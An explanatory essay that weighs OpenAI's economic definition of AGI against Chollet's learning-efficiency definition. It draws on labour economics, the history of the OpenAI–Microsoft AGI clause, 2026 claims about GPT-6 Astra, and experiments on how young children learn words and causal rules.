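# Should general intelligence be defined by economically valuable work or by learning efficiency?

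## The two definitions and how a definition can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with general intelligence, as opposed to a narrow system such as a chess program or a spam filter, which people build for one task and would have to rebuild for another. AI companies, researchers and governments disagree about what AGI requires. Under the economic definition, AGI is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under the learning-efficiency definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills, and AGI is a machine that does this as well as people do. A machine could meet one definition but not the other.

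### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, popularized the economic definition. Its Charter, a short statement of principles, commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted this definition on 10 April, when the Charter was new.

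In OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous" rules out tools that need a person to direct every step. "Outperform humans" sets human performance as the bar, so the system may make mistakes as long as people make more or worse ones. "Economically valuable work" limits the tasks to roughly those that somebody pays for. "Most" sets how many of them the system must cover, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether to count jobs, tasks or wages. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, summarizes the definition as breadth and autonomy.

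The wording sets no condition on how the system acquired its abilities. If engineers spent twenty years programming a system by hand to do every trade, it would qualify just as a machine that learned the trades in a week would. Chollet's definition, which comes next, centers on that difference.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This phrase doesn't mention work, and "smarter" raises the question of what intelligence is, which the Charter's wording avoided.

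### Chollet's wording

The learning-efficiency definition comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks ...".

Two people learning bridge illustrate the terms in Chollet's definition. Skill is how well each of them plays. Priors are the relevant information a player has before the first hand, so someone who has played whist, a similar game, for years starts with more. Experience is the relevant new information a player receives while learning, so a hand from which she learns nothing adds none. Generalization difficulty is how far the hands she eventually faces go beyond those she practised on. If both players end up equally good, the one who started with fewer priors and needed less practice was the more efficient learner.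 This comparison covers only bridge, but scope, the set of tasks compared, has to be broad for general intelligence. Chollet then turned the definition into a formula.

He included this qualification because developers can, as he put it, "buy" skill. Given enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can reach almost any level of performance on a task its makers know in advance, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a task they had not foreseen.

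OpenAI defines AGI, which a machine either is or is not, while Chollet defines intelligence, which comes in degrees, and he denies that general intelligence is a property a system simply has or lacks. His definition needs a threshold before it can serve as a rival definition of AGI. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests descended from Chollet's paper, sets that threshold at human level by defining AGI as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize calls the economic definition a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

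### Tasks that need intelligence, tasks nobody prepared for

The disagreement is older than both definitions. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the field as the science of getting machines to perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chollet contrasts this with a definition from another founder, John McCarthy, which the AI-evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo paraphrased as saying that machines should do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

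Minsky's test is whether a machine can perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. The economic definition also tests performance on human tasks, but it adds breadth and autonomy and replaces "would require intelligence" with "economically valuable". This has an advantage, because it is easier to observe whether people are paid for a task than whether the task requires intelligence. McCarthy's test is whether a machine can do tasks it was not prepared for. The learning-efficiency definition makes this measurable by considering how much prior knowledge and experience a machine needs to learn a new skill.

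The researchers' views were less neatly divided than their slogans. Chollet points out that McCarthy, though interested in generality, thought the way to achieve it was through better knowledge bases, meaning larger stores of explicitly written facts. A 2007 survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions into one, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition combines both ideas, since achieving goals is skill and the wide range implies coping with environments the agent was not built for.

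The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction in people between crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated, and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems. A vocabulary test draws mostly on crystallized intelligence, while a puzzle with unfamiliar shapes draws mostly on fluid intelligence. Chollet maps the two onto skill and skill acquisition. ARC Prize aims to test only fluid intelligence, arguing that tasks requiring language or cultural knowledge would favour whoever had already been exposed to it.

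In people the distinction often makes little practical difference, because scores across intelligence tests correlate. Someone with a large vocabulary learned it from a limited number of conversations and books. A machine may have learned from most of the written record, so its vocabulary is much weaker evidence of how well it would handle the shapes.

### Conditions and counterexamples

A complete definition must state conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for belonging to a kind. A condition is necessary if everything of the kind meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is of the kind. Suppose we define a bird as an animal that flies. Flying is not necessary, because penguins are birds that do not fly, and it is not sufficient, because bats fly but are not birds. One flightless bird is enough to show that flying is not necessary, however many other birds fly,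 because the definition is meant to cover every bird.

Critics of the economic definition offer two counterexamples. A young child is intelligent but does no paid work, which suggests that economic output isn't necessary for intelligence. A boiler thermostat does valuable work but learns nothing, which suggests that economic output isn't sufficient either. These cases count against the Charter's definition only if they apply to its exact wording.

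A definition can also fail by treating learning as sufficient for intelligence. Chollet holds that a system must be able to learn if it is to adapt and acquire new skills, but that training on data is "no guarantee of generalization or intelligence". His example is a lookup table that stores every situation it has met and answers a new one by copying the response to the nearest stored one. The table learns in a minimal sense, and with unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would remain useless at anything else. His definition needs the efficiency clause to exclude such a system.

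Chollet's definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so a counterexample to it would be a pair of systems that it ranks in the wrong order. Such a pair is harder to find than a counterexample to a yes-or-no definition, because someone must first estimate the priors and experience of both systems.

People can also reject a counterexample. Markets, companies and biological evolution pursue something like goals in many environments and adapt when conditions change, so they seem to fit the definition that Legg and Hutter distilled, yet hardly anyone calls them intelligent. One could conclude that the definition is too loose, but Chollet concludes that people withhold the word because these systems are not human-like enough. No rule settles whether to revise the definition or the intuition. The three-year-old is a strong example because most people would reject a definition before they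 agreed that the child lacks intelligence.

### Definition, measure and symptom

Much of the dispute comes from confusing definitions, measures and symptoms, which medicine keeps separate. Influenza is defined as infection with a particular virus. The amount of virus in a patient's body is a measure of it, and a fever is a symptom, which counts as evidence of the infection. Many people with a fever don't have influenza, and some people with influenza have no fever. These cases would refute a definition of influenza as fever, but they only make fever weaker evidence, and doctors still find it useful.

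Chess shows how people can confuse skill with general ability. In 1973 Allen Newell listed what the game involves in human players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many people then expected that a machine would need the same abilities to play at the top level, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with almost none of them. Chollet argues that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have used a general ability to learn the game, but not in a machine that reached the same skill another way.

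The historian of AI Pamela McCorduck criticized this pattern, in which each time a computer managed some feat, critics said the feat was not thinking after all. Her criticism is fair to anyone who offered chess as the definition of intelligence and then withdrew it. But someone who treated chess only as a symptom of intelligence could reasonably stop relying on it, as a doctor does when a symptom turns out to have other causes. Few people said beforehand which of the two they meant.

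The economic definition can also be read as a definition, a measure or a symptom. Read as a definition, it says that general intelligence is the ability to outperform people at most paid work, and the child and the boiler control are at least the right sort of objection. Read as a measure, it gives the share of work a machine can do, and the objection would be that this share can rise without any improvement in the ability to learn. It is strongest as a symptom, because paid work is varied and keeps changing, so a machine that outperformed people at most of it would very probably be able to learn, whatever one thinks intelligence is. ARC Prize criticizes it as a measure. OpenAI can reply that the Charter was never meant to measure intelligence, and that the effect on work is what matters to a company worried about what its machines will do to the world.

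Chollet's sentence also straddles the line, because he calls intelligence "a measure" and wanted a definition that researchers could turn directly into a test. He writes that many definitions may be valid in different contexts, and he does not present his own as the "one true" definition or expect broad agreement on it. He offers it as a tool for directing research toward flexible machines and giving new tests something to quantify. This protects it from some counterexamples, since a tool only has to work. But if a definition should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, then "incorrect", ARC Prize's word for the economic definition, is too strong, and Chollet could say at most that it is the wrong tool for what he wants to do.

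### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and noted that Astra had been trained on Nvidia hardware (Free Press Journal, *'AGI Has Arrived'*). He had said much the same in March.

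The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, examined these statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and reported that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Press reports also differed on OpenAI's standard. Business Standard quoted the Charter, whereas Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave "generally smarter than humans" as OpenAI's definition.

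Under the Charter's definition, results on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, would have been obvious evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left GDPval out, although they included results on office tasks. Brockman leaned towards a view much closer to McCarthy's than to the Charter's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he gave before the launch, the interviewer suggested that AGI had to do with learning continuously. Brockman called the term "almost this blurry thing" and said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, however engineers build the memory.

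Less money depends on the term AGI than when it was a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman, from a report in The New Stack, as saying that AGI is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But the OpenAI Charter still relies on the term. It promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares the Charter's values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Judging whether that condition has been met requires a definition of AGI.

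## What "most economically valuable work" means when taken literally

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in one sentence, and OpenAI doesn't explain any of the terms in it. Each term can be read in several ways, so whether a machine qualifies can depend on the reading.

### Readings of the Charter's terms

A system might count as highly autonomous if it finishes each assigned task without step-by-step direction. A stricter reader would require it to hold down a whole job and work out for itself what needs doing next. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, mentions a case where the difference matters. An AI running a small San Francisco shop by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Today's models can pay a bill or answer a leave request when asked, but this one lacked the judgment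 to run the business. Autonomy also depends on how much failure an employer will accept. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work alone for 12 hours if it had to succeed only half the time, and for about 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time.

"Outperform humans" leaves open which humans. A machine could beat a random adult at surgery and still be useless in a hospital, so the sensible comparison is with people who do each job for a living. No one person comes close to meeting that standard across a whole economy. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that any human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, but suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. Press summaries also blur how much better the machine has to be. Fortune (2025)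 gave OpenAI's definition as performing tasks "as well or better than a human", which a machine could meet by only matching humans.

A system can be better than people at a job and still be too expensive to use. If a system wrote better legal briefs than any lawyer but charged a million dollars for each, nobody would hire it. If "outperform" includes price, that system doesn't meet the definition until it gets cheaper, even if its abilities stay the same. Employers may also go on paying people for work that machines do better. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, makes this point with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties generally gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write ten contracts or clean four rooms in an hour, and a person can write one contract or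 clean two rooms. Cleaning a room means giving up two and a half contracts if the machine does it, but only half a contract if the person does. As long as machines are scarce, their owner will use them for contracts and pay people to clean, even though the machines clean twice as fast. Cleaning then counts as work that machines can do better than people, but not as work that machines do.

Whether a machine can do "most" work depends on whether work is measured in jobs, wages or tasks. Suppose a town has 60 carers and cleaners who earn $20,000 a year each, and 40 lawyers and engineers who earn $100,000 each. A machine that did all the professional work would cover 40% of the jobs and 77% of the wages, while one that did all the caring and cleaning would cover 60% of the jobs and 23% of the wages. If every job consisted of ten equal tasks and a machine could do six of the ten in each, it would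 cover 60% of the tasks but no complete job.

If "economically valuable" means paid, cooking dinner counts in a restaurant but not at home, even though the home-cooked dinner may be worth as much to the people who eat it. One could estimate a price for unpaid cooking and child care and count them too, which would lower the share of economically valuable work that a system confined to a computer can do.

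Whether "work" includes physical work may matter more than anything else. Fortune wrote "cognitive tasks", but OpenAI wrote "work" without any restriction, which would include physical jobs such as roofing. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides by one of the early leaders of AI research, lists a sample of 22 jobs from a US job bank of more than 1,500. Eight are mainly manual, among them roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. Three others, security guard, tour guide and shop assistant, normally require someone to be there in person. A system without a body could do at most the remaining eleven, which is half the sample and therefore not "most". The sample is small and gives a geographer the same weight as a retail salesperson, so it can't be used to estimate the share in a real economy. But assuming that "work" means "computer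 work" may decide whether a system meets the definition before anyone tests it.

### A list that moves

Even if everyone agreed on how to read the phrase, the list of paid work would still change, partly because of the machines themselves. When machines take over a kind of work, its price falls, and people move to work that machines can't do or that nobody had thought of before.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Ten kinds of work each pay $10 billion in wages, and for simplicity customers spend exactly the total, $100 billion, on the results. Machines take over six of the ten, and the price of what those six produce falls to a third, so customers get the same amount for $20 billion instead of $60 billion. They spend the $40 billion they save on the four remaining kinds of work and on some new kinds, and the people who do that work now earn $80 billion.

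| What one counts | Total | Machines' part | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old list, at the old wages | $100 billion | $60 billion | 60% |
| What customers now spend on all work | $100 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| The work employers now pay people for | $80 billion | $0 | 0% |

The machines have the same abilities in every row. The 60% reflects those abilities and the old wages, while the 20% also depends on prices and on how much customers want. If the price had fallen to a tenth, the share would be 6% instead of 20%. If customers in the 20% case had bought three times as much, the share would be back at 60%. So a system could do nearly all the desk work in a country at very low prices and still account for a small part of what the country spends.

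The 0% is nearly true by definition, because employers don't pay people for work that machines do more cheaply. By this measure, machines can reach a high share only while they are already better but employers haven't yet switched, or while there are too few machines to go round, as with the cleaners above. A high figure would therefore reflect slow adoption more than the machines' capability.

Something like this happened to farming. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now. Judged by the jobs of that time, farm machinery outperforms humans at a large part of all work, perhaps most of it. People don't describe farm machinery that way today because farming is now a small part of the economy.

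In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the AI researcher Togelius (2024) uses this history to argue against the definition. Whenever machines or animals took over people's work, he argues, people found new things to do that they could barely have imagined before. Nobody a thousand years ago expected rheumatologists or management consultants. He therefore finds it "preposterous" to claim that a technology will be better than us at whatever work we invent in response to it. He adds that the definition depends on the time and culture. A language model sent back to the distant past with a computer and a big battery could advise people on the harvest but could not bring it in, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers. Togelius concludes that AGI is a useless concept and that the economic definition may be the worst version of it.

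The history supports Togelius only if future machines resemble past ones. Threshing machines could not learn other jobs, so the people they displaced could move to other work. A machine that learned new jobs as quickly and cheaply as people do could take that work too, and the claim Togelius finds preposterous would be true of it. Nilsson (2010), a history of the field, cites the economist Robin Hanson, who compares machines to a rising sea and the tasks that people still do best to high ground. Hanson thinks machines may eventually do every task better than people, though automation may also slow this down by creating new tasks that people do best.

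If the list of economically valuable work keeps changing, the economic definition becomes more like the learning-efficiency definition. To outperform people at most work year after year, a system has to keep acquiring skills that nobody prepared it for, or its makers have to keep rebuilding it. A system that needs rebuilding for every new job is hard to call highly autonomous.

The simplest reply to Togelius is to fix the list of jobs at a date. MIRI suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. A fixed list makes the definition testable, but the result then depends on the date chosen. Today's language models would do badly on a list from the year 1000 but do much better on one from 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, because by then a great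 many people worked at desks. This counts against using the share as a measure of intelligence, since the same model gets two very different figures. Someone who only wants to know what AI will do to society can use the current list.

A fixed list of tasks also becomes outdated. Programmers might automate half of the tasks of 2018 over fifty years by writing ordinary software, without any event that people would recognize as the arrival of AGI. OpenAI wrote "systems" in the plural, so its wording doesn't clearly exclude a collection of narrow ones.

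### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Acceptable performance is a lower bar than "outperform". In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted, Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that machines would never be able to do all those jobs. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of them.

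Nilsson dealt early on with the problem that the list of jobs changes over time. MIRI quotes him as saying that the test should be whether we have the capability to automate jobs, whether or not anybody has done it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. In his later book, he also ties the list to the time of writing with the word "now", writing that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that can do "what we now pay humans to do".

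People who trace the economic definition back to Nilsson tend to miss the direction of his claim. In 2005 he wrote that achieving human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. This makes the ability to automate paid work a necessary condition for human-level AI. If machines couldn't do most paid work, Nilsson would deny that anyone had built human-level AI. If they could, nothing in his sentence would commit him to saying that any of them was at human level. OpenAI's phrase "by which we mean" runs in both directions, so that doing the work is also enough. (The case of the young child raises doubts even about the weaker claim, although "human-level" suggests that Nilsson had adults in mind.)

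Nilsson had a reason to stop short of the stronger claim, because he saw that jobs could also be automated by building a special-purpose system for each. He argued against that approach in the same article and asked for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Elsewhere he called such systems "habile", meaning that they could learn to use tools as people do.

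Nilsson made this demand concrete in 1996 with a challenge to build a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building, not one specially equipped for robots. It would have to do any task the occupants might reasonably expect from a machine with its sensors and arms. They could instruct and train it, but nobody could reprogram it, and it had to work for a year without returning to the factory. Nilsson did not think its builders could foresee every task, so the robot would have to learn some of them on the spot. This is nearly the same as McCarthy's requirement that machines do what they have not been prepared for.

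Nilsson wanted a machine that learns, and he proposed paid work as the test of whether anyone had built one. The test doesn't fit that goal perfectly, because a laboratory could raise the fraction of automated jobs in the way he advised against. MIRI, which leaned towards the employment test as its working definition, assumed that a machine with general intelligence would train itself in all the required skills, but the test doesn't check how a machine got its skills.

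### The case for the definition

The economic definition uses loose terms, but it can be checked against facts that people already record. Employers know what they pay for, and statistical offices publish wages by occupation. Customers who choose a machine over hiring someone provide better evidence than a demonstration staged by the machine's maker. These records lag behind ability, and they can't settle which reading of the Charter is right. But once people agree on a reading, they can use these records to check whether a machine meets the definition. Disputes about whether a machine understands what it is doing can be harder to resolve, because the two sides may not even agree on what would count as evidence.

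The definition also concerns an outcome that matters to people with no interest in theories of intelligence. A bookkeeper wants to know whether a machine will take over her work, and a finance ministry that taxes wages wants to know how many bookkeepers there will be. Nilsson expected the prospect of replacing people with cheaper machines to drive AI research, whatever anyone thought of human-level AI as a scientific goal. The definition therefore at least describes something companies are trying to build.

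Another advantage of the definition is that it takes no position on how a mind works. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford argued that aircraft fly without imitating birds and that AI need not imitate people either. Driverless cars are a good example. According to the MIRI post, an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken such a car for a sign that AGI had arrived. Google built its car with the help of what the post calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country in advance. Because those maps replace much of what a human driver works out on the spot, they matter a great deal for measuring intelligence, but much less for predicting what will happen to taxi drivers.

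*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, responds to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, who had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in and that turned out not to exist. The post agrees that general intelligence may be a mirage as a scientific goal, since a mind consists of separate capabilities such as memory and speed, but argues that AGI makes sense as a product, just as a word processor does. "Processing words" is not a single scientific ability either, and we still pay people to write. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it changed the office of the 1960s, where many specialized workers, mostly women, handled text by hand. AGI would be a machine that does a much larger bundle of tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone.

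This argument answers the charge that the idea is incoherent, and it explains why the boundary can stay vague without doing harm. Nobody needed to know the exact day the word processor arrived. The argument is less useful to those who need an exact date for the arrival of general intelligence, as OpenAI and Microsoft did for several years.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) lists the companies' later statements in order. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu describes this as a safeguard for the Charter's promise that AGI would benefit everyone, since something that important should not belong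 to one company. The clause also gave OpenAI leverage. Fortune notes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature announcement.

In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the two companies had tied the term to a sum of money in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes the agreement as defining AGI as systems that can outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and that also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion. Another summary, which Willison quotes, mentions only the money and requires the "ability to generate" it. The summaries leave unclear whether a system must generate the money or only be able to, and the Charter has the same ambiguity about work.

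A profit threshold is easier to check than "most work", but it measures earnings rather than capability. If competitors sold similar systems and drove down the price of automated work, OpenAI's systems could do most of the world's work and still earn too little to qualify. OpenAI was losing money when the report appeared and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so by this definition AGI was years away however capable its models became.

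In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less would also depend on that declaration, because Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that counted as AGI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also tied the revenue share to the panel's decision, which would therefore have affected a large amount of money. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed.

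Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same announcement of an amended agreement without the trigger. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies may now have one too. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman told journalists in September that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new statement of principles that Altman published in April also gives AGI less room than OpenAI's Charter did.

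The parties tried OpenAI's own judgment, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and ended with two calendar dates. This does not show that the definition failed its one practical test. Companies prefer fixed dates for many reasons, and the Huxiu article does not infer a motive from the sequence of events. The panel never had to rule on a declaration of AGI, so we don't know whether experts could have agreed on one.

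## Young children: learning ability without economic output

A three-year-old could not hold any of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, not even dishwasher. Yet she is learning to talk, to guess what other people want and to work the television, and nobody programmed her to do any of it. The argument against the economic definition goes like this:

1. A three-year-old can do almost no paid work.
2. A three-year-old has general intelligence.
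3. So it is possible to have general intelligence without being able to do most paid work.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but people can still dispute the second premise or deny that the conclusion matters to a definition of *artificial* general intelligence.

Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, reports that even in forager cultures, which live by hunting and gathering, children don't support themselves until they are at least 15, so the first premise doesn't only reflect school and child labour laws. By about age seven, chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat. Human children learn the most before about age five, when they contribute very little.

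Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thinks these facts are connected. People often have to choose between using what they know and finding out more, as when they pick between a favourite restaurant and an unknown one. She suggests that evolution divided the two between stages of life, so that adults feed children while the children explore. Four-year-olds are impulsive, easily distracted and bad at planning, which makes them unsuited to most jobs but may also lead them to consider possibilities that a focused adult would ignore. This is a hypothesis about evolution, and Gopnik wasn't writing about AGI, but if she is right, economic output is lowest at the age when people learn fastest.

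Alan Turing, who devised the test that Nilsson wanted to replace, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, and he wanted a quicker way. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and therefore easy to program. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another design. A new child machine would have no skills that anyone would pay for, and neither would a machine that couldn't learn at all. The experimenter needs to distinguish them, but can't use paid work to do so until their education is well under way.

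### Learning a word

Most people accept the second premise without evidence, but experiments show more exactly what young children can do. *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) reviews a study by Carey and Bartlett in which an adult asked three-year-olds to "bring me the *chromium* one. Not the red one, the *chromium* one." Seven to ten days later, 8 of the 19 children picked the right object out of nine, when about two would have done so by guessing. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and about a week after that, 10 of the 19 understood it.

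Vasilyeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2025), in *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain*, gave children aged five to seven one chance to learn a new word. Each child saw a tray with four familiar objects and an unfamiliar one, such as a rare tool, and was asked for something with a made-up name like "vapa". Eighteen of the 20 children chose the unfamiliar object, presumably because they already knew names for the others. Minutes later, the children's brains responded less strongly to the new word than to made-up words they hadn't learned, which the researchers interpret as the beginning of a memory. The evidence for that is thin, because the test of whether learning affected new words differently from familiar ones fell just short of statistical significance.

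Young children can pick out the right object for a new word and soon forget the word. Wojcik describes a study by Horst and Samuelson in which two-year-olds worked out a word by elimination but did not know it five minutes later, when tested with wrong choices that were equally unfamiliar. In another, by Vlach and Sandhofer, about 70% of three-year-olds understood a new word right after hearing it, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after a month. But when the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name and got the child to say it, just over 60% still knew the word a month later. So it is an exaggeration to say that children learn words permanently from one exposure, but they can often guess a meaning from one and keep it after a few good ones, which is still very little experience.

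### Working out how a machine works

Gopnik and Sobel invented the "blicket detector" for *Detecting blickets* (2000), a set of experiments with children aged two to four. The detector is a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on top. Children can't tell which blocks are blickets by looking, so they have to work it out from which ones set off the box.

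*Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, which recounts the early studies with children, describes two sequences. In the first, block A set off the machine alone, block B failed to, and then the two together set it off twice. Children said that only A was a blicket. In the second, each block was tested alone. A set off the machine three times, while B failed once and then set it off twice. Children said that both were blickets. In both sequences, the machine lit up all three times A was on it and two of the three times B was on it, so children who only kept count would have given the same answer both times. Instead, they took account of what else was on the machine. According to *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*, most 19-month-olds can already draw the inference in the first sequence.

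Children also look for causes they haven't seen. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, two-year-olds saw a box light up for no visible reason and later saw an experimenter press a button. Eleven of 16 toddlers looked from the button to the box, as if they expected the button to be the cause of the light. Only 4 of 16 did so when they had earlier seen the experimenter make the box light up.

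Young children sometimes learn better than adults. A machine might need only one block to set it off, or it might need two together, and people tend to expect the first. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues showed 25 children, with an average age of 4.8, and 28 undergraduates a machine that only a pair of blocks could set off. Then they brought out new blocks. Block D failed three times alone and block E failed once alone, but D and F together worked twice, and all three together worked once. Nobody tried F alone, so F might have been enough by itself, or the machine might have needed both D and F.

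The researchers asked which blocks to use to turn the machine on. Of the 25 children, 21 chose more than one block, while 18 of the 28 adults chose a single block. When asked about D, 92% of the children called it a blicket, against 25% of the adults. In another group, which had first seen single blocks work, no child chose more than one, so the children weren't choosing several blocks by default. Children who saw no earlier examples also favoured the one-block rule, but they gave it up more readily when the evidence went against it.

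Gopnik reports that the result held for low-income children and adults in Peru. In another task from her laboratory, some blocks brought rewards and others brought penalties, depending on a combination of colour and pattern. After one bad result, adults avoided every block of the same colour, for example, and so never learned the rule, while preschoolers kept trying blocks and learned it. She adds that adults do better than children on nearly all laboratory tasks, so these results are exceptions. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* reports that the wider evidence on how such flexibility develops is conflicting, probably because researchers have used different tasks and populations.

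Adults may also do worse when they can only watch. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults test any combination of four objects on a similar machine, while another 102 each watched one of these people's tests. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers. The study included no children, so it can't show that adults catch up with them, but it shows that the adults in earlier studies could infer the unusual rule.

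The same researchers gave the task to six language models. Earlier model-based agents had shared the adults' bias towards the ordinary rule, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), and four of the six models still did poorly when the machine needed two objects. But OpenAI's GPT-5 got both the rule and the objects right in 22 of 24 trials, and the smaller GPT-5-mini in 15 of 24, compared with 34 of 51 adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally stayed below the "top human" group, but they defined that group by its perfect scores, so no model could have beaten it. Stronger models have appeared since. Inferring an unusual rule from a few examples is good evidence that children have a general ability, but it no longer separates them from machines. The remaining difference is how much each had encountered before the test.

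### How much language each has met

Children hear about 17,000 words a day on average, according to *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words*. At that rate, a child hears about 19 million words by age three. Meta reported training its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If four tokens make about three words, that is about 600,000 times as much language as the three-year-old has heard.

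A trained model can also use a made-up word correctly after reading one definition, but this doesn't show that it learns words as fast as a child, because it has already trained on trillions of words and a child has heard only millions. Carey and Bartlett's three-year-olds had much less to go on when they had to work out what "chromium" meant.

The ratio supports the claim that a child learns to talk from far less language than today's models need, but it doesn't measure how much more intelligent she is. She also sees and handles the things that words name, and people talk to her about what she is looking at. Evolution gave her a brain that may come with some built-in knowledge of objects and people, which Chollet would count among her priors. The model also learns far more than she does. Children of three or four use about 1,500 words, as Vasilyeva and colleagues note, while a language model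 can write in dozens of languages and in computer code.

### Replies on behalf of the economic definition

The definition in OpenAI's Charter covers only machines, so it doesn't classify children, but it would exclude a machine that learns as well as a child does. Suppose somebody builds a working version of Turing's child machine. It learns words after hearing them a few times, figures out unfamiliar gadgets by playing with them, and will be able to do most jobs after fifteen years of schooling. When first built, it can't do any. Anyone who grants that a human child has general intelligence should say the same of this machine, since the two differ only in what they are made of.

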